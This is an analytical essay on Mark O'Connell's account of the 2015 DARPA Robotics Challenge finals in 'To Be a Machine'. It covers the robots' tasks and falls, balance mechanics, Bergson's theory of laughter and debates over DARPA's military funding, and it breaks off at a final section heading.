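# Mark O'Connell on the DARPA Robotics Challenge in "To Be a Machine"

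## The book and the competition

*To Be a Machine* (2017) is a work of reportage by the Irish writer Mark O'Connell about transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death. In one chapter, he visits a fairground in Pomona, California, for the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, where teams of engineers sent their robots through a mock disaster site. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US Department of Defense, organised and paid for the event.

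### O'Connell and his subject

O'Connell came to technology from literature. He wrote a doctorate on John Banville's novels at Trinity College Dublin, then reviewed books for Slate. Not long after college he wrote a piece on transhumanism for a small Dublin magazine, but he told Henderson, in *The best books on Transhumanism*, that he never thought of it as a serious topic until his first child was born. The birth made him worry about fragility and death, and transhumanists proposed to address both.

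O'Connell has no scientific training, and for a while this bothered him a good deal. In a 2017 interview with The Millions, *Mark O’Connell Doesn’t Want to Be a Cyborg*, he described listening to arguments in which no step seemed illogical but the conclusion struck him as insane. He could say so on a gut level, but he lacked the skills to take the arguments apart. He eventually decided that a literary outsider might suit the subject, and that his ignorance was "a feature of the book rather than a bug".

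In the book, O'Connell visits Alcor, a company in Arizona that freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them, and a group near Pittsburgh whose members implant electronic devices under their own skin. He rides with Zoltan Istvan, who campaigned for US president in 2016 from a coffin-shaped bus, promising to defeat death. He also meets people concerned with superintelligence, an artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. One of them is Nate Soares, then the new director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose office contained little besides chairs, a whiteboard, and a desk with a laptop and a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

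The robot chapter comes after the conversations about superintelligence, probably near the middle of the book. O'Connell mentions Soares in its opening as someone he has already talked to, and Harris (2017), in *To Be A Machine by Mark O’Connell [Annotated]*, a reader's guide that goes through the chapters in order, puts a short note on the first robots directly after the chapter on the dangers of AI. Readers therefore come to the scenes in Pomona having just read that machines may soon outthink and even exterminate the human race.

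O'Connell (2018) was not persuaded of that, but he admits in *Aventures chez les transhumanistes*, the French translation of the book, that his doubts owe more to temperament than to argument. He distrusted the prophecies of doom because they looked to him like the reverse side of the prophecies of bliss, in which humans live for ever in the company of benevolent machines. He adds that he knows next to nothing about the scientific grounds for the fear, and that those grounds are probably excellent. This limits what his scepticism can prove. He is a good witness to what people told him and to how it felt to be in the room, but he does not claim to have tested whether they were right.

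In *To Be a Machine by Mark O'Connell*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Nicole Clark complained that O'Connell's transhumanists come across as caricatures and that he portrays them all as extremists. O'Connell told The Millions that he had wanted to be won over and that the people he met seemed far more human to him by the end, but that he never understood why anyone would want to be disembodied data.

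### A toy robot and a walking machine

Clark observes that O'Connell's chapters tend to start with an anecdote, move on to a portrait of a person, and then draw a parallel with O'Connell's own way of thinking. The robot chapter does start with an anecdote. O'Connell writes that the transhumanists had all assured him, with varying degrees of conviction, that robots were the future in one form or another. He was thinking about this at breakfast while his son played with a small robot O'Connell had brought home from San Francisco. As the toy tottered across the table like Frankenstein's monster, O'Connell wondered what part real robots would play in the boy's life, and how many of the careers he had imagined for him would still exist in twenty years.

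On another day, after watching a couple of episodes of a cartoon, O'Connell's son stopped him in the hallway and announced that he was a walking machine. The boy then circled his father's legs, walking jerkily like a robot. O'Connell found the remark odd, as he did most of what his son said.

O'Connell then admits that he had been thinking a lot about robots without ever having seen a real one at work, so he did not quite know what he was thinking about. He later heard of a contest in which leading robotics engineers would pit their machines against one another in conditions dangerous or stressful for people. The New York Times had called it "Woodstock for robots", and he immediately decided that he had to be there.

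O'Connell went to Pomona to replace his mental picture of robots with something he had seen for himself. That picture came from films, a toy and the predictions of people who were mostly talking about software. The contest dealt with different problems, such as grip, balance and getting through doors.

### From Fukushima to Pomona

The challenge grew out of the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima, Japan. Radiation, toxic contamination and the danger of collapse can keep workers out of places where someone needs to turn a valve or clear a path, and the robots of the time were of limited use as substitutes. DARPA wrote on the challenge's website that most of them either worked in tightly controlled settings such as factories and laboratories or needed a person to direct every move. The agency wanted robots that could enter a damaged building designed for humans and use the tools they found there.

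The programme ran from 2012 to 2015 and had three rounds. In the first, in June 2013, teams of programmers guided a virtual robot through three sample tasks. The second, known as the trials, followed in December 2013 at a motor-racing track in Homestead, Florida, where sixteen teams brought physical robots and attempted eight separate tasks. DARPA gave them half an hour for each task and let them reset the robots in between. Cables supplied power and communications, and overhead lines could catch a robot that fell. A Japanese company, SCHAFT, won with 27 points out of a possible 32. Google had by then bought the company, which later withdrew from the finals in Pomona to concentrate on a commercial product.

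The finals on 5 and 6 June 2015 were the third and last round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA said afterwards that it had never planned to continue the challenge beyond that month. Clark is therefore mistaken when she writes that DARPA holds a robotics competition every year, with a different theme each time. The agency's earlier contests, including the Grand Challenges for driverless vehicles, may have given her that impression.

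DARPA also measured the robots against small children. It told the public to expect something like a one-year-old at the trials, with plenty of stumbles, and hoped for roughly the competence of a two-year-old by the finals, meaning that a robot could carry out a simple command such as "Close the valve" without further help. This is called supervised autonomy. A human operator chooses the steps, and the robot works out and carries out the movements. If the operator orders the robot to open a door, the robot has to find the handle, judge the force and move its limbs. The opposite is teleoperation, in which the operator dictates each motion.

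### The course

Each robot had one hour to complete eight tasks in a row, running on its own batteries. Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018), in *NimbRo Rescue*, describe the course from the point of view of a competing team, from the University of Bonn. The tasks came in this order:

1. The robot drives a small utility vehicle to the disaster site. ScienceBlog gives the distance as 100 metres.
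2. It gets out of the vehicle.
3. It opens a door and enters a building.
4. It finds a valve and turns it.
5. It takes a cutting tool and makes a hole in a piece of drywall.
6. It performs a surprise task, which DARPA kept secret beforehand. The official account of the finals, by Strauss, Pratt and Orlowski among others, identifies it as "Plug and Switch".
7. It crosses either rough terrain or a field of debris. The terrain consisted of tilted cinder blocks, and Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, report that robots with wheels took the debris while every two-legged robot that got that far took the blocks.
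8. It climbs a flight of stairs.

Teams earned one point for each completed task, for a maximum of eight. They could skip the car and let the robot walk, but *Robots Are Terrible At Driving Cars*, in Popular Science, pointed out that this lost them a quarter of the available points, because driving and getting out counted as separate tasks. Every team had two tries at the course. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015) reports that the better try counted as the official score and that time broke ties. Because time only broke ties, the Bonn team, which did seven tasks in 34 minutes, finished behind a team that needed 55 minutes for all eight.

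The robots no longer had the safety lines of 2013. DARPA announced that no one could help a robot that fell or got stuck, and that it would have to get up by itself. To qualify, new teams had to submit videos of their robots doing five things, including getting up from a prone position. The rule against human help was looser in practice than DARPA had announced. Atkeson and colleagues, who competed, were surprised at how many robots needed people to intervene physically during the finals, and remarked that a rescue robot is no use in a disaster if it needs rescuing itself.

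### The bad radio link

DARPA also deliberately degraded the radio connection between the robots and their operators. This was realistic, since a disaster can knock out communications, but Strauss and colleagues write that the designers also wanted to encourage supervised autonomy. An operator who steers a robot joint by joint must receive a steady flow of pictures and send a steady flow of commands, which becomes painfully slow with little bandwidth. An order to turn a valve requires almost no bandwidth, so a team whose robot could act on such an order would lose little when the connection failed.

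The degraded link applied to the indoor part of the course, from the valve to the rough terrain. Schwarz and colleagues combined a channel that carried little data with hardly any delay and one that carried a lot of data late, so the operators had a current view of the robot and a more detailed but somewhat delayed one.

The operators sat out of sight of the course and saw it only through the robot's sensors. Spectators in the grandstand could see the robot but not its operators. During a long pause, they might easily assume the robot was computing its next move, when the operators could equally have been waiting for an image to arrive. This limits any eyewitness account of the finals, including O'Connell's.

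### Teams, prizes and public

The winner received $2 million, the runner-up $1 million and the third-placed team $500,000. Sources give the number of competing teams as 23, 24 or 25, but the right number is 23. DARPA (2015) announced in March that 25 teams had qualified, eleven of them through the trials and fourteen new ones. In the last days before the event and on its opening day, the press reported 24, including Crowe (2015), in *Watch 4 Robots Conquer a DARPA Finals Test Course*, and Gizmodo. DARPA's final standings list only 23 teams, omitting two that had qualified, Intelligent Pioneer from China and NEDO-Hydra from Japan. Pellerin also counts twelve American teams and eleven from elsewhere, and Andra Keay, in Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015), states that 25 qualified and 23 competed. The figure of 24 may date from a moment when only one of the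 two missing teams had dropped out, though none of these sources explains it.

Before the event, DARPA expected the teams to bring about fifteen different robot designs. Seven teams planned to use the same one, an upgraded version of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, a humanoid robot with a head, two arms and two legs. Other teams built robots with four legs, or with wheels or tracks attached to their limbs.

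Admission was free, and more than 10,000 people came over the two days. Robohub's *DARPA Robotic Challenge Finals begin* (2015) describes four copies of the course, a full grandstand, and an exhibition hall with more than eighty exhibitors. O'Connell brought a friend from Ireland. He told The Millions that the event was among the most enjoyable things he did while traveling for the book, and that it began to disturb him only later, when he thought about it seriously.

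## What the robots could do, and why their falls were funny

The competition stopped for lunch at midday on the first day of the finals. The crowd cheered as "My Hero" by the Foo Fighters played over the loudspeakers and a giant screen replayed the morning's boldest feats, in which robots got out of vehicles, opened doors and pulled levers. O'Connell (2020), in *Cómo ser una máquina*, the Spanish translation of his book, describes a crowd of technology enthusiasts, DARPA staff, marines and young parents with their children. Earlier, the screen had shown a commentator at a curved desk with DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, and the commentator had called the event the Super Bowl of robots.

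O'Connell enjoyed the morning far more than he had expected, mainly because it was funny. One robot stood motionless for fifteen minutes, then its knees began to shake and it fell over sideways. Another opened the door, tripped on the frame and landed on its face. A third reached for the valve, missed it by several centimetres, made the anticlockwise turn in empty air and fell head first in the same direction. Engineers in helmets carried the fallen robots off on stretchers.

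O'Connell adds that he saw a great many robots fall backwards off the stairs, which is probably comic exaggeration. Unless he was counting replays, he cannot have seen very many, because the stairs were the last task and few robots tried them. Only ten teams scored more than four points even in their better run, and Atkeson and colleagues note that two of those ten, NimbRo and RoboSimian, never tried the stairs.

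Of the robots, O'Connell writes most about Running Man, an Atlas entered by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). He writes that it walked from the car to the door like a very drunk man trying to prove that he had only had a couple of glasses with dinner. Then almost nothing happened for ten or fifteen minutes, until its hand touched the doorknob, the door swung open and the crowd burst into applause.

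O'Connell suggests DARPA may have cut the radio link during the pause. This is doubtful, because the planned disruption only began inside the building. But unplanned failures did occur. Atkeson and colleagues lost contact with their robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where DARPA had promised a full connection. Or Running Man's operators may just have been working out what to do next.

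### The results

Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks within the hour:

| Place | Team | Robot | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST, South Korea | DRC-Hubo, two legs with wheels on the knees and feet | 44:28 |
| 2 | IHMC, Florida | Running Man, two legs | 50:26 |
| 3 | Tartan Rescue, Carnegie Mellon University | CHIMP, four limbs with tracks | 55:15 |

Four more teams scored seven points, and four scored none.

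Atkeson and colleagues reviewed the videos afterwards. They give no total number of falls, but write that most of the humanoids fell and that no two-legged robot that fell got up again. They were surprised that robots with wheels or tracks also had trouble. Two fell, and two more, including the winner, came close.

CHIMP fell but was able to get up. IEEE Spectrum reports that it had opened the door and was about to go through when it moved its legs from an unstable position and toppled sideways against the doorframe. Its team had barely thought about such a fall and hadn't prepared for one. The robot got back on its tracks without anyone running in to help and finished the course, though it crashed the car on the second day.

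A two-legged robot could also stay upright. The joint team of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon tried every task on both days with an Atlas and never fell. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues credit software that detected when the robot was about to lose its balance and stopped it so that a person could intervene. Avoiding falls took time, and the team used 56 of its 60 minutes to score seven points.

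### How an operator and a robot shared a task

No robot at the finals was fully remote-controlled, and none was fully autonomous. From the account by Atkeson and colleagues, turning the valve under supervised autonomy went roughly like this for most teams:

1. The operator looks at the robot's camera pictures and laser measurements and marks the area where the valve is.
2. The software works out the valve's exact position and size.
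3. The software takes its stored plan for turning a valve and fills in those numbers.
4. It plans the footsteps to the valve. The operator can move any that look wrong.
5. The robot walks up and turns the valve, and its own software keeps it balanced throughout. The operator watches and can stop it.

If everything went well, the operator did little more than the first step. Otherwise, the operator could take more detailed control by choosing a grasp or a foothold, guiding the hand in one direction, or even moving a single joint. Teams wanted to switch between these levels of control quickly.

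The teams knew beforehand what kind of valve and door handle to expect, so most had programmed just one way of doing each task. No robot in Pomona could follow an instruction such as "turn valve 204 one full turn" the way a person can, by finding the valve on a map and choosing a method that suits it.

Engadget (2015) reports that after the Atlas robot used by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team fell, its sensors began to give nonsensical readings. The engineers switched to a different sensor mode and instructed the robot to use its left arm instead of its right, and it went on to climb the stairs. The engineers diagnosed the fault and chose the remedy, but they did not have to work out every movement of the left arm.

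In *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, Knight (2015) found large differences between teams. MIT's operators could point to an area that might contain a lever and let the robot do the rest. The Bonn team had nine people controlling its robot in different tasks, and one of them sometimes wore a virtual reality headset. IHMC's operator took over more of the decisions if the robot seemed stuck or a simulation predicted trouble.

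Gill Pratt, who organised the challenge for DARPA, warned against reading too much into movements that looked eerily natural. He told Knight that the robots were "incredibly dumb" and "mostly just puppets". The comparison is fair when it comes to understanding the task, since a human knew what the valve was for, decided when to turn it and usually found it. But a puppeteer also holds the puppet up, which no operator could have done for a walking robot over a poor radio link. The robots had to balance by themselves, and many of them visibly failed to.

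### Why a heavy robot topples

Running Man weighed 386 pounds (175 kilograms). Jerry Pratt, who led the IHMC team and is not the Pratt who organised the challenge for DARPA, planned its steps with a method called capture point. Scientific American's *The Clumsy Quest to Perfect the Walking Robot* defines the capture point as the place on the ground that a walker's foot must reach to stop the body from falling.

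In the simplest model, which treats the body as a single weight on top of a massless leg, the capture point lies ahead of the body by this distance:

distance = speed × √(height of the centre of mass ÷ gravitational acceleration)

For a centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, the square root is about 0.3 seconds. A robot moving forward at 0.3 metres per second therefore has its capture point about 9 centimetres in front of it. If its foot covers that point, the robot can stop by shifting the pressure under its sole. Otherwise, it has to take another step.

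The robot also has to correct its balance quickly. In the same model, the distance between the capture point and the edge of the foot grows about 27-fold in a second if nothing corrects it, so a two-centimetre miss becomes about half a metre. This is why small errors mattered so much. One Japanese team's robot, from AIST-NEDO, misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain.

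The formula does not include the robot's weight, so a light robot of the same height would tip over just as fast. Weight still matters because heavy limbs are slow to swing into place. Jerry Pratt told Scientific American that Running Man sensed its own position far faster than a person can, since its software recalculated its balance a thousand times per second. But it lacked light, flexible legs that could respond in time. A heavy metal body is also more likely to break when it lands.

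### Running Man and DRC-Hubo

Running Man fell twice on the first day. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's final report on the project, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), explains both falls in detail.

The first fall happened on the cinder blocks, as the robot stepped from a high, flat block down to a tilted one. Stepping forward and down requires the rear ankle to bend a long way, but an Atlas ankle does not bend far. Once the ankle reaches its limit, the pressure moves to the front edge of the foot and the robot can no longer use the sole to control its balance. The team knew they could address this problem by changing the robot's posture before such a step, but this time the operators did not realise that the step required it. Running Man fell backwards, and Jerry Pratt, watching through the robot's camera,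 suddenly saw blue sky on his monitor.

The team reset the robot and got it across the blocks with the right settings. By then the team was short of time, and at the stairs the robot behaved erratically and fell on the first step. The engineers blamed haste, a programming bug and a wobble that the earlier fall had probably caused. They still had seven points.

Overnight the team fixed the bug and changed their stair-climbing strategy. On the second day they went slowly and completed every task in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. In the laboratory they had done all the tasks except driving in less than 40 minutes. One person operated the robot, a co-pilot read out reminders from a checklist of earlier mistakes, and two more planned the run. According to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, the team then had Running Man walk in a triumphant circle at the top of the stairs,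 where its damaged hip made it lurch to one side before it shut down without warning.

DRC-Hubo won by walking as little as possible. Its designer, Jun Ho Oh, originally wanted it to walk the whole course, but it kept having difficulties in tests and a colleague talked him out of the plan. On flat ground the robot knelt and rolled on wheels attached to its knees and feet. Kneeling gave it a low centre of mass and a wide base, and rolling removed the risk of misplacing a step. At the debris, it turned its upper body 180 degrees and pushed the rubble aside with the soles of its feet.

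Oh told Scientific American that a robot that walks successfully 99 per cent of the time in the laboratory will run into the remaining one per cent in reality. Aaron Ames, who builds walking robots at the Georgia Institute of Technology, "didn't love" the use of wheels. Tony Stentz, the leader of the CHIMP team, replied in effect that engineers who insist on two legs may rule out the best solution. The course favoured Stentz's side of the argument because much of it was flat, which a collapsed building might not be.

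### What the teams blamed

Atkeson and colleagues asked the teams to report what had gone wrong and why, to settle a dispute about whether speed had made CHIMP fall. Its operators had gone as fast as they could, and someone had claimed that it would not have fallen at the pace of the slower Atlas team. The answers suggest that speed mattered because operators under time pressure made mistakes. No robot moved fast enough to lose its balance through speed alone.

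Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error, which led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the issue and left convinced that the operators were. Operators were responsible for the robots' good performance as well as for many failures. Atkeson and colleagues recommend simpler controls, ideally a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

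IHMC, MIT and the Worcester team all missed software bugs despite extensive testing in simulation and on copies of the course. Many programs also worked poorly when conditions changed slightly. KAIST, for example, had trouble because the drill bit in Pomona was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.

The Worcester team's Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, before something broke. Its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time, and the forearm motors overheated and shut down. The Bonn team's motors also overheated, whereas KAIST had put a lot of effort into cooling.

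The evidence is limited because teams took part voluntarily and judged their own mistakes, and the paper does not count the falls in each category. The categories also overlap. IHMC's report attributes one of Running Man's falls to operator error and the other to software, but the operator's mistake mattered only because the ankle could not bend further, and the software bug occurred when the robot was already damaged and being rushed.

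Atkeson and colleagues were also startled that no robot held on to the stair railing or put a hand on a wall. They remark that even drunk people have the sense to do that, so O'Connell's comparison of Running Man to a drunk was rather generous. Programmers avoided contact, even where it would have made the task physically easier, because each new contact changes the calculations for the whole body.

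### Why O'Connell laughed

O'Connell reacted to the robots' falls much as he would to a person's. He could not imagine laughing at a toaster that dropped out of a car, or at an upright rifle that toppled over. He concluded that the robots' human shape must have let him identify with them. He writes that there is cruelty in such laughter, but also empathy.

Other spectators felt empathy without laughing. O'Connell overheard two women on the event's staff talking about a robot that had just fallen. One found the fall very sad, and the other had felt bad for the robot. Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015) describes cries of sympathy from the crowd, like those when a figure skater falls. People who only saw the video of the falls could not hear these cries. Later that day, in the exhibition area, O'Connell felt a rush of pity when a small robot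 called Pepper repeatedly failed to understand a request to hug a little girl.

He also wondered whether the slapstick served a purpose, perhaps an unconscious one, by raising the robots to the level of humans in more than physical ability. There is some support for this, since DARPA titled its own video of the falls "A Celebration of Risk" and the IHMC team programmed its robot to show off for the crowd. But this may have been just good publicity. Atkeson and colleagues complained that a compilation by IEEE Spectrum, with 1.4 million views in its first month, had taught the public little except that robots are slow and fall down.

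O'Connell explains his own laughter with an idea from *Laughter*, a book by the French philosopher Henri Bergson. He names Bergson and quotes his claim that the movements of a human body are funny exactly to the extent that they remind us of a mere machine. O'Connell admits that he had never quite understood this and that it may have stayed with him for that reason. Nicole Clark, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, writes that O'Connell's thoughts "echo" Bergson and quotes the same sentence, which could give the impression that she, rather than O'Connell, made the connection.

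Bergson was thinking of people, such as a man who stumbles and falls while running down the street. Passers-by laugh because his legs carried on mechanically when he should have adapted to the obstacle. It is funny to see stiffness where we expect a living being to be supple. The Atlas robots fit this description well. Atkeson and colleagues observed that they fell with their legs in the air and their joints not moving.

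Bergson also thought that only human things are funny, and that we laugh at an object or an animal when we see something human in it. This would explain the toaster. But Bergson thought we have to stop feeling for the victim for a moment to laugh, while O'Connell laughed and sympathised at once.

O'Connell then reverses the theory, arguing that a robot is funny because it resembles a person who resembles a machine. It cannot be funny for resembling a machine, since it already is one. In the English text, as quoted in Clark's review, he writes that the falls reflected "the strange sense in which humans were themselves mere machines".

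According to the engineering record, many of the blunders came from the unseen operators. Running Man fell off the cinder blocks after an operator, under time pressure, sent it down a step without preparing it. O'Connell was therefore partly watching an ordinary human mistake, though he believed he was reacting to a machine as if it were a fellow human.

### Mere machines

The sentence about mere machines is surprising coming from O'Connell. In his first chapter, he explains that transhumanism depends on a mechanistic view of people, in which a person is a physical machine and can be fully described as one. Transhumanists add that people have a duty to become more powerful and useful machines. O'Connell says in that chapter that he is not a transhumanist, and later he finds it hard to see the liberation they hope for as anything but annihilation.

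Taken literally, O'Connell's words concede their premise that people are machines. But a fall is weak evidence for it, because it shows only that a human body obeys the same mechanics as any other object of its height, which no one disputes. That doesn't establish that a description of the mechanism would be complete, and certainly not that anyone ought to upgrade it. O'Connell is also careful to write of a "strange sense" in which people are machines, so presumably there are other senses in which they are not.

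Laughing at a fall is evidence of how people see each other, but it leaves open what they are made of. Bergson's theory might seem to count against the mechanistic view, because if people were only machines, it is hard to see why a fall should be a comic reminder of it. A transhumanist has a good answer, which is that we normally think of people in terms of what they want and intend, and a fall makes us think for a moment about levers and weight. Both descriptions could be true of the same physical machine.

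O'Connell can laugh at the thought that he is a machine, but he objects more firmly when someone else treats a person as one. Later in the chapter he quotes the historian Lewis Mumford, who argued that rulers turned people into machines long before inventors built machines to replace them. His examples include the slaves who hauled stones for the pyramids and the rowers chained to their benches in Roman galleys.

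## The military money behind the robots

Mumford's pyramid builders and galley slaves served rulers who had armies, and a military power also backed the robots in Pomona. The show was cheerful and focused on rescue, but O'Connell writes that DARPA, which ran it, had "an interest in the methodology of efficient violence". Paul Laity quotes the phrase in his Guardian review of the book.

The phrase describes the agency but leaves open what, if anything, was wrong with the contest. It could mean that the military paid for the robots, that armies could use what the engineers learned, or that the talk of rescue was a pretext. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal, though they are easy to confuse.

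### How reviewers read the passage

O'Connell links the US military to both Silicon Valley and cyborgs. He writes that Silicon Valley's roots lie "deep in the blood-rich soil of war", a line quoted by the historian W. Patrick McCray in *Silicon Valley’s Bonfire of the Vainglorious* (2017). In a passage on cyborgs quoted in a getAbstract summary, he finds it unsurprising that the American government has long wanted to merge people with machinery for military purposes.

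Annie Jacobsen makes a similar connection in her history of DARPA. According to Mother Jones' *The Pentagon's Brain* (2015), a short review of that history, the agency dabbles in transhumanism in the hope of breeding superior fighters, and also works on weapons that could decide by themselves whom to kill. This helps to explain why a book about people who want to live for ever includes a robot contest, since transhumanists and generals both find the human body too weak for their purposes.

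Anna McFarlane gives the harshest reading in *Book Review*, published on the blog of the journal Medical Humanities. She writes that the pratfalls charmed O'Connell but that he noticed a "sinister subtext", "the desire to create invulnerable beings" who would strengthen America's military dominance. McFarlane is writing about what the military ultimately wants, so although "invulnerable" is an odd word for machines that engineers carried off on stretchers, their failures are not evidence for or against her claim.

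Other readers made the chapter sound more warlike than it was. The French publisher of O'Connell's book promises encounters with developers of war robots, although the machines in Pomona carried no weapons. Jason Heller's review for NPR, published by Michigan Public as *'To Be A Machine' Digs Into The Meaning Of Humanity*, lists Arati Prabhakar, who directed DARPA from 2012 to 2017, among the people O'Connell's quest takes him to. In the lunchtime scene, at least, O'Connell had only seen her on the giant screen. Heller adds that her agency's robotics work has fostered everything from killer robots to robots that hug people. The hugging robot is presumably Pepper, a commercial product of the Japanese company SoftBank rather than a result of DARPA's work.

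### What DARPA paid for

The largest single purchase on record was the Atlas robots. SAM Daily (2012), a digest of US government contract notices, lists an award of $10,882,438 to Boston Dynamics on 10 August 2012. The money was for a set of identical humanoids. AFCEA's *Boston Dynamics to Build Humanoid Robots for DARPA* gives the terms as cost plus a fixed fee, which means the government covered the company's expenses and paid an agreed sum on top. DARPA therefore bore most of the financial risk if the robots proved harder to build than expected.

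DARPA bought the robots to lend to the teams that wrote the best software, not for soldiers. IEEE Spectrum reported after the virtual round in June 2013 that the top six teams would each receive funding and an Atlas robot. A group of programmers could therefore enter without building a robot, which few universities could have afforded.

Teams entered on different tracks. On Track A, DARPA funded selected teams to develop their own robot and its software. Track D teams also built their own robot but paid for everything themselves. After the trials in December 2013, DARPA chose eight teams to receive up to $1 million each. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that the agency had $8 million to divide among them, subject to negotiation. The eight included a NASA laboratory, several universities and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

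SCHAFT, the winner of the trials, then switched to the self-funded track. DARPA gave no reason, but mentioned Google's takeover of SCHAFT in its announcement. It also added three finalists that had each scored only eight of the 32 points at the trials. One of them, KAIST, won the finals in Pomona.

The Atlas contract, the $3.5 million in prizes and the grants after the trials come to about $22.4 million, if DARPA handed out all $8 million of those grants. The programme must have cost considerably more, since this total leaves out the earlier grants and the cost of staging three rounds. The Air Force Research Laboratory, a Navy engineering centre and the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology also helped to organise the trials.

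The grants may have affected the results. Five of the seven teams that scored at least seven points in Pomona were among the eight that DARPA had picked for grants after the trials. But DARPA picked them because they were already good, so the standings can't show how much the money helped.

The military therefore did pay, though not for everyone. The payments are on public record. DARPA's list of prizes includes the awards to KAIST and the Florida institute, alongside a $1 million prize from a programme to design an infantry fighting vehicle. The agency used the same method and the same kind of budget for rescue robots and armoured vehicles.

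### Whether armies could use the robots

After the 2013 trials, the sociologist Jenny Davis proposed asking of any new technology where it comes from and who benefits from it. She said she was not arguing for or against DARPA or its robots. The contracts show where the robots came from, but not who would benefit from them.

A robot that can use human tools in a damaged building would suit an army as well as a fire brigade, especially if it could take orders from someone with little or no training in robotics, as DARPA hoped. Soldiers also have to open doors and climb stairs in wrecked buildings, and an enemy who jams their radios causes much the same trouble as a disaster that knocks out the network. McCray calls such technologies dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military purposes. He suggests a stronger term for driverless cars, "civilianized", because defence agencies paid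 for so much of the early work.

In Gizmodo's *Prelude to a Robot Uprising*, Matt Novak reports hearing a woman in the grandstand ask the man beside her whether the issue ever gave him pause. The man replied that any technology can be militarised and that he could not speak for DARPA.

The man was right, but his answer is too general to be much use, since it applies equally to a kitchen knife and a cruise missile. The robots in Pomona were far from being weapons. None of the eight tasks required a robot to find, follow or aim at a person. Their operators sat in a garage about a quarter of a mile away and needed most of an hour to get even the best of them through the course. A military that wanted to kill someone by remote control in 2015 already had armed drones, and had no need of a robot that could fall over on stairs. The Pentagon could realistically hope for a machine that might one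 day carry loads, clear rubble or inspect a building, and perhaps later do something more violent.

### Whether rescue was a pretext

DARPA begins its description of the programme by explaining that the Defense Department's strategic plan calls on the armed forces to conduct humanitarian and disaster relief operations. Rescue was thus one of the military's own missions, and DARPA said so publicly. This makes it difficult to argue that the agency was using rescue as a pretext to hide a military interest. It also means that the contest was not simply for the benefit of civilian emergency services.

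Gill Pratt gave Novak a more personal account of how it began. About twenty years earlier, as a junior professor, he had gone to DARPA for an unrelated meeting and suggested sending legged robots up Mount Washington in New Hampshire, by the hiking trails rather than the road. The officials were surprised and encouraged him to become a programme manager one day so that he could carry out the idea himself.

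If Pratt remembered this correctly, he wanted a contest for walking machines well over a decade before Fukushima, so the nuclear disaster can't have been his only reason, though it supplied the scenario and the urgency. This gives the sceptics some support, but his older reason came from a mountain hike and had nothing to do with a battlefield.

The entry rules also fit badly with a hidden military purpose. Pratt said that DARPA admitted teams from allies and competitors of the United States alike, excluding only the few countries with which American law forbids business. The entrants included a team from Hong Kong and one from mainland China, which later withdrew. Pratt insisted that the withdrawal had nothing to do with politics. Two other DARPA officials would not discuss it on the record, and Novak never found out the reason. An agency that wanted to keep a new weapon to itself would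 have been unlikely to invite a Chinese team and pay its largest prize to a South Korean one. DARPA might have done both to see what foreign engineers could do, but there is no evidence of this.

Novak complained mainly about publicity. He called the event "an advertisement for DARPA" and thought that the agency expected every reporter to write that the robots would one day help in disasters, would not stage an uprising and were funny when they fell over. He reminded his readers that DARPA's explicit mission is national defence. In a video at the exhibition, DARPA's deputy director, Steven Walker, said, "Here at DARPA we don't do science for science's sake."

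Novak found that the signs at the exhibition gave a selective history of the agency. The US government founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, so that America would create technological surprises rather than be caught off guard by them. The signs celebrated GPS, better radar and the ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. They left out Operation Igloo White, in which American forces scattered sensors over the jungle in Laos to find targets for bombers during the Vietnam War.

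Prabhakar also liked to talk about GPS and the internet. These examples show what became of the inventions, but not why the military paid for them. Nicole Clark writes in the Los Angeles Review of Books that DARPA's technology is meant for the army but often leads to consumer products.

Sometimes the military keeps the results for itself. In the early 1980s, DARPA-funded researchers worked on telescopes that correct for atmospheric blurring, because the armed forces wanted to spot and destroy Soviet missiles. The researchers had solved the problem by 1983, but astronomers, who badly needed the same technique, only learned of it in 1991. Novak takes the story from Ann Finkbeiner's book *The Jasons*, in which the physicist Freeman Dyson estimates that secrecy delayed progress in the field by ten years.

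The teams in the Robotics Challenge performed in front of a grandstand and published their methods, and Atkeson and colleagues even published their mistakes. Anyone could learn from these publications, including a rescue service, a car manufacturer or a foreign army.

Pratt gave the critics one good piece of evidence when he summed up the finals. He said that one might expect big metal robots to frighten people, and he counted the crowd's sympathy for them among the biggest lessons of the challenge. DARPA evidently cared whether the public liked its robots, but that doesn't mean it was insincere about what it intended to do.

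A subtler version of the critics' case does not depend on anyone being insincere. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), David Gray Widder, Sireesh Gururaja and Lucy Suchman studied the Defense Department's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, concentrating on those addressed to AI researchers. They argue that the label "basic research" lets academics work towards military goals without having to face the moral questions this raises. An engineer who spends three years on balance and grip may honestly think of nothing else. The paper is about Pentagon funding in general, so it cannot show what DARPA intended in Pomona. But it suggests that asking whether rescue was a pretext puts too much weight on motives, because the military can benefit from the research whatever the engineers and their programme manager intended.

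### Boston Dynamics and armed robots after 2015

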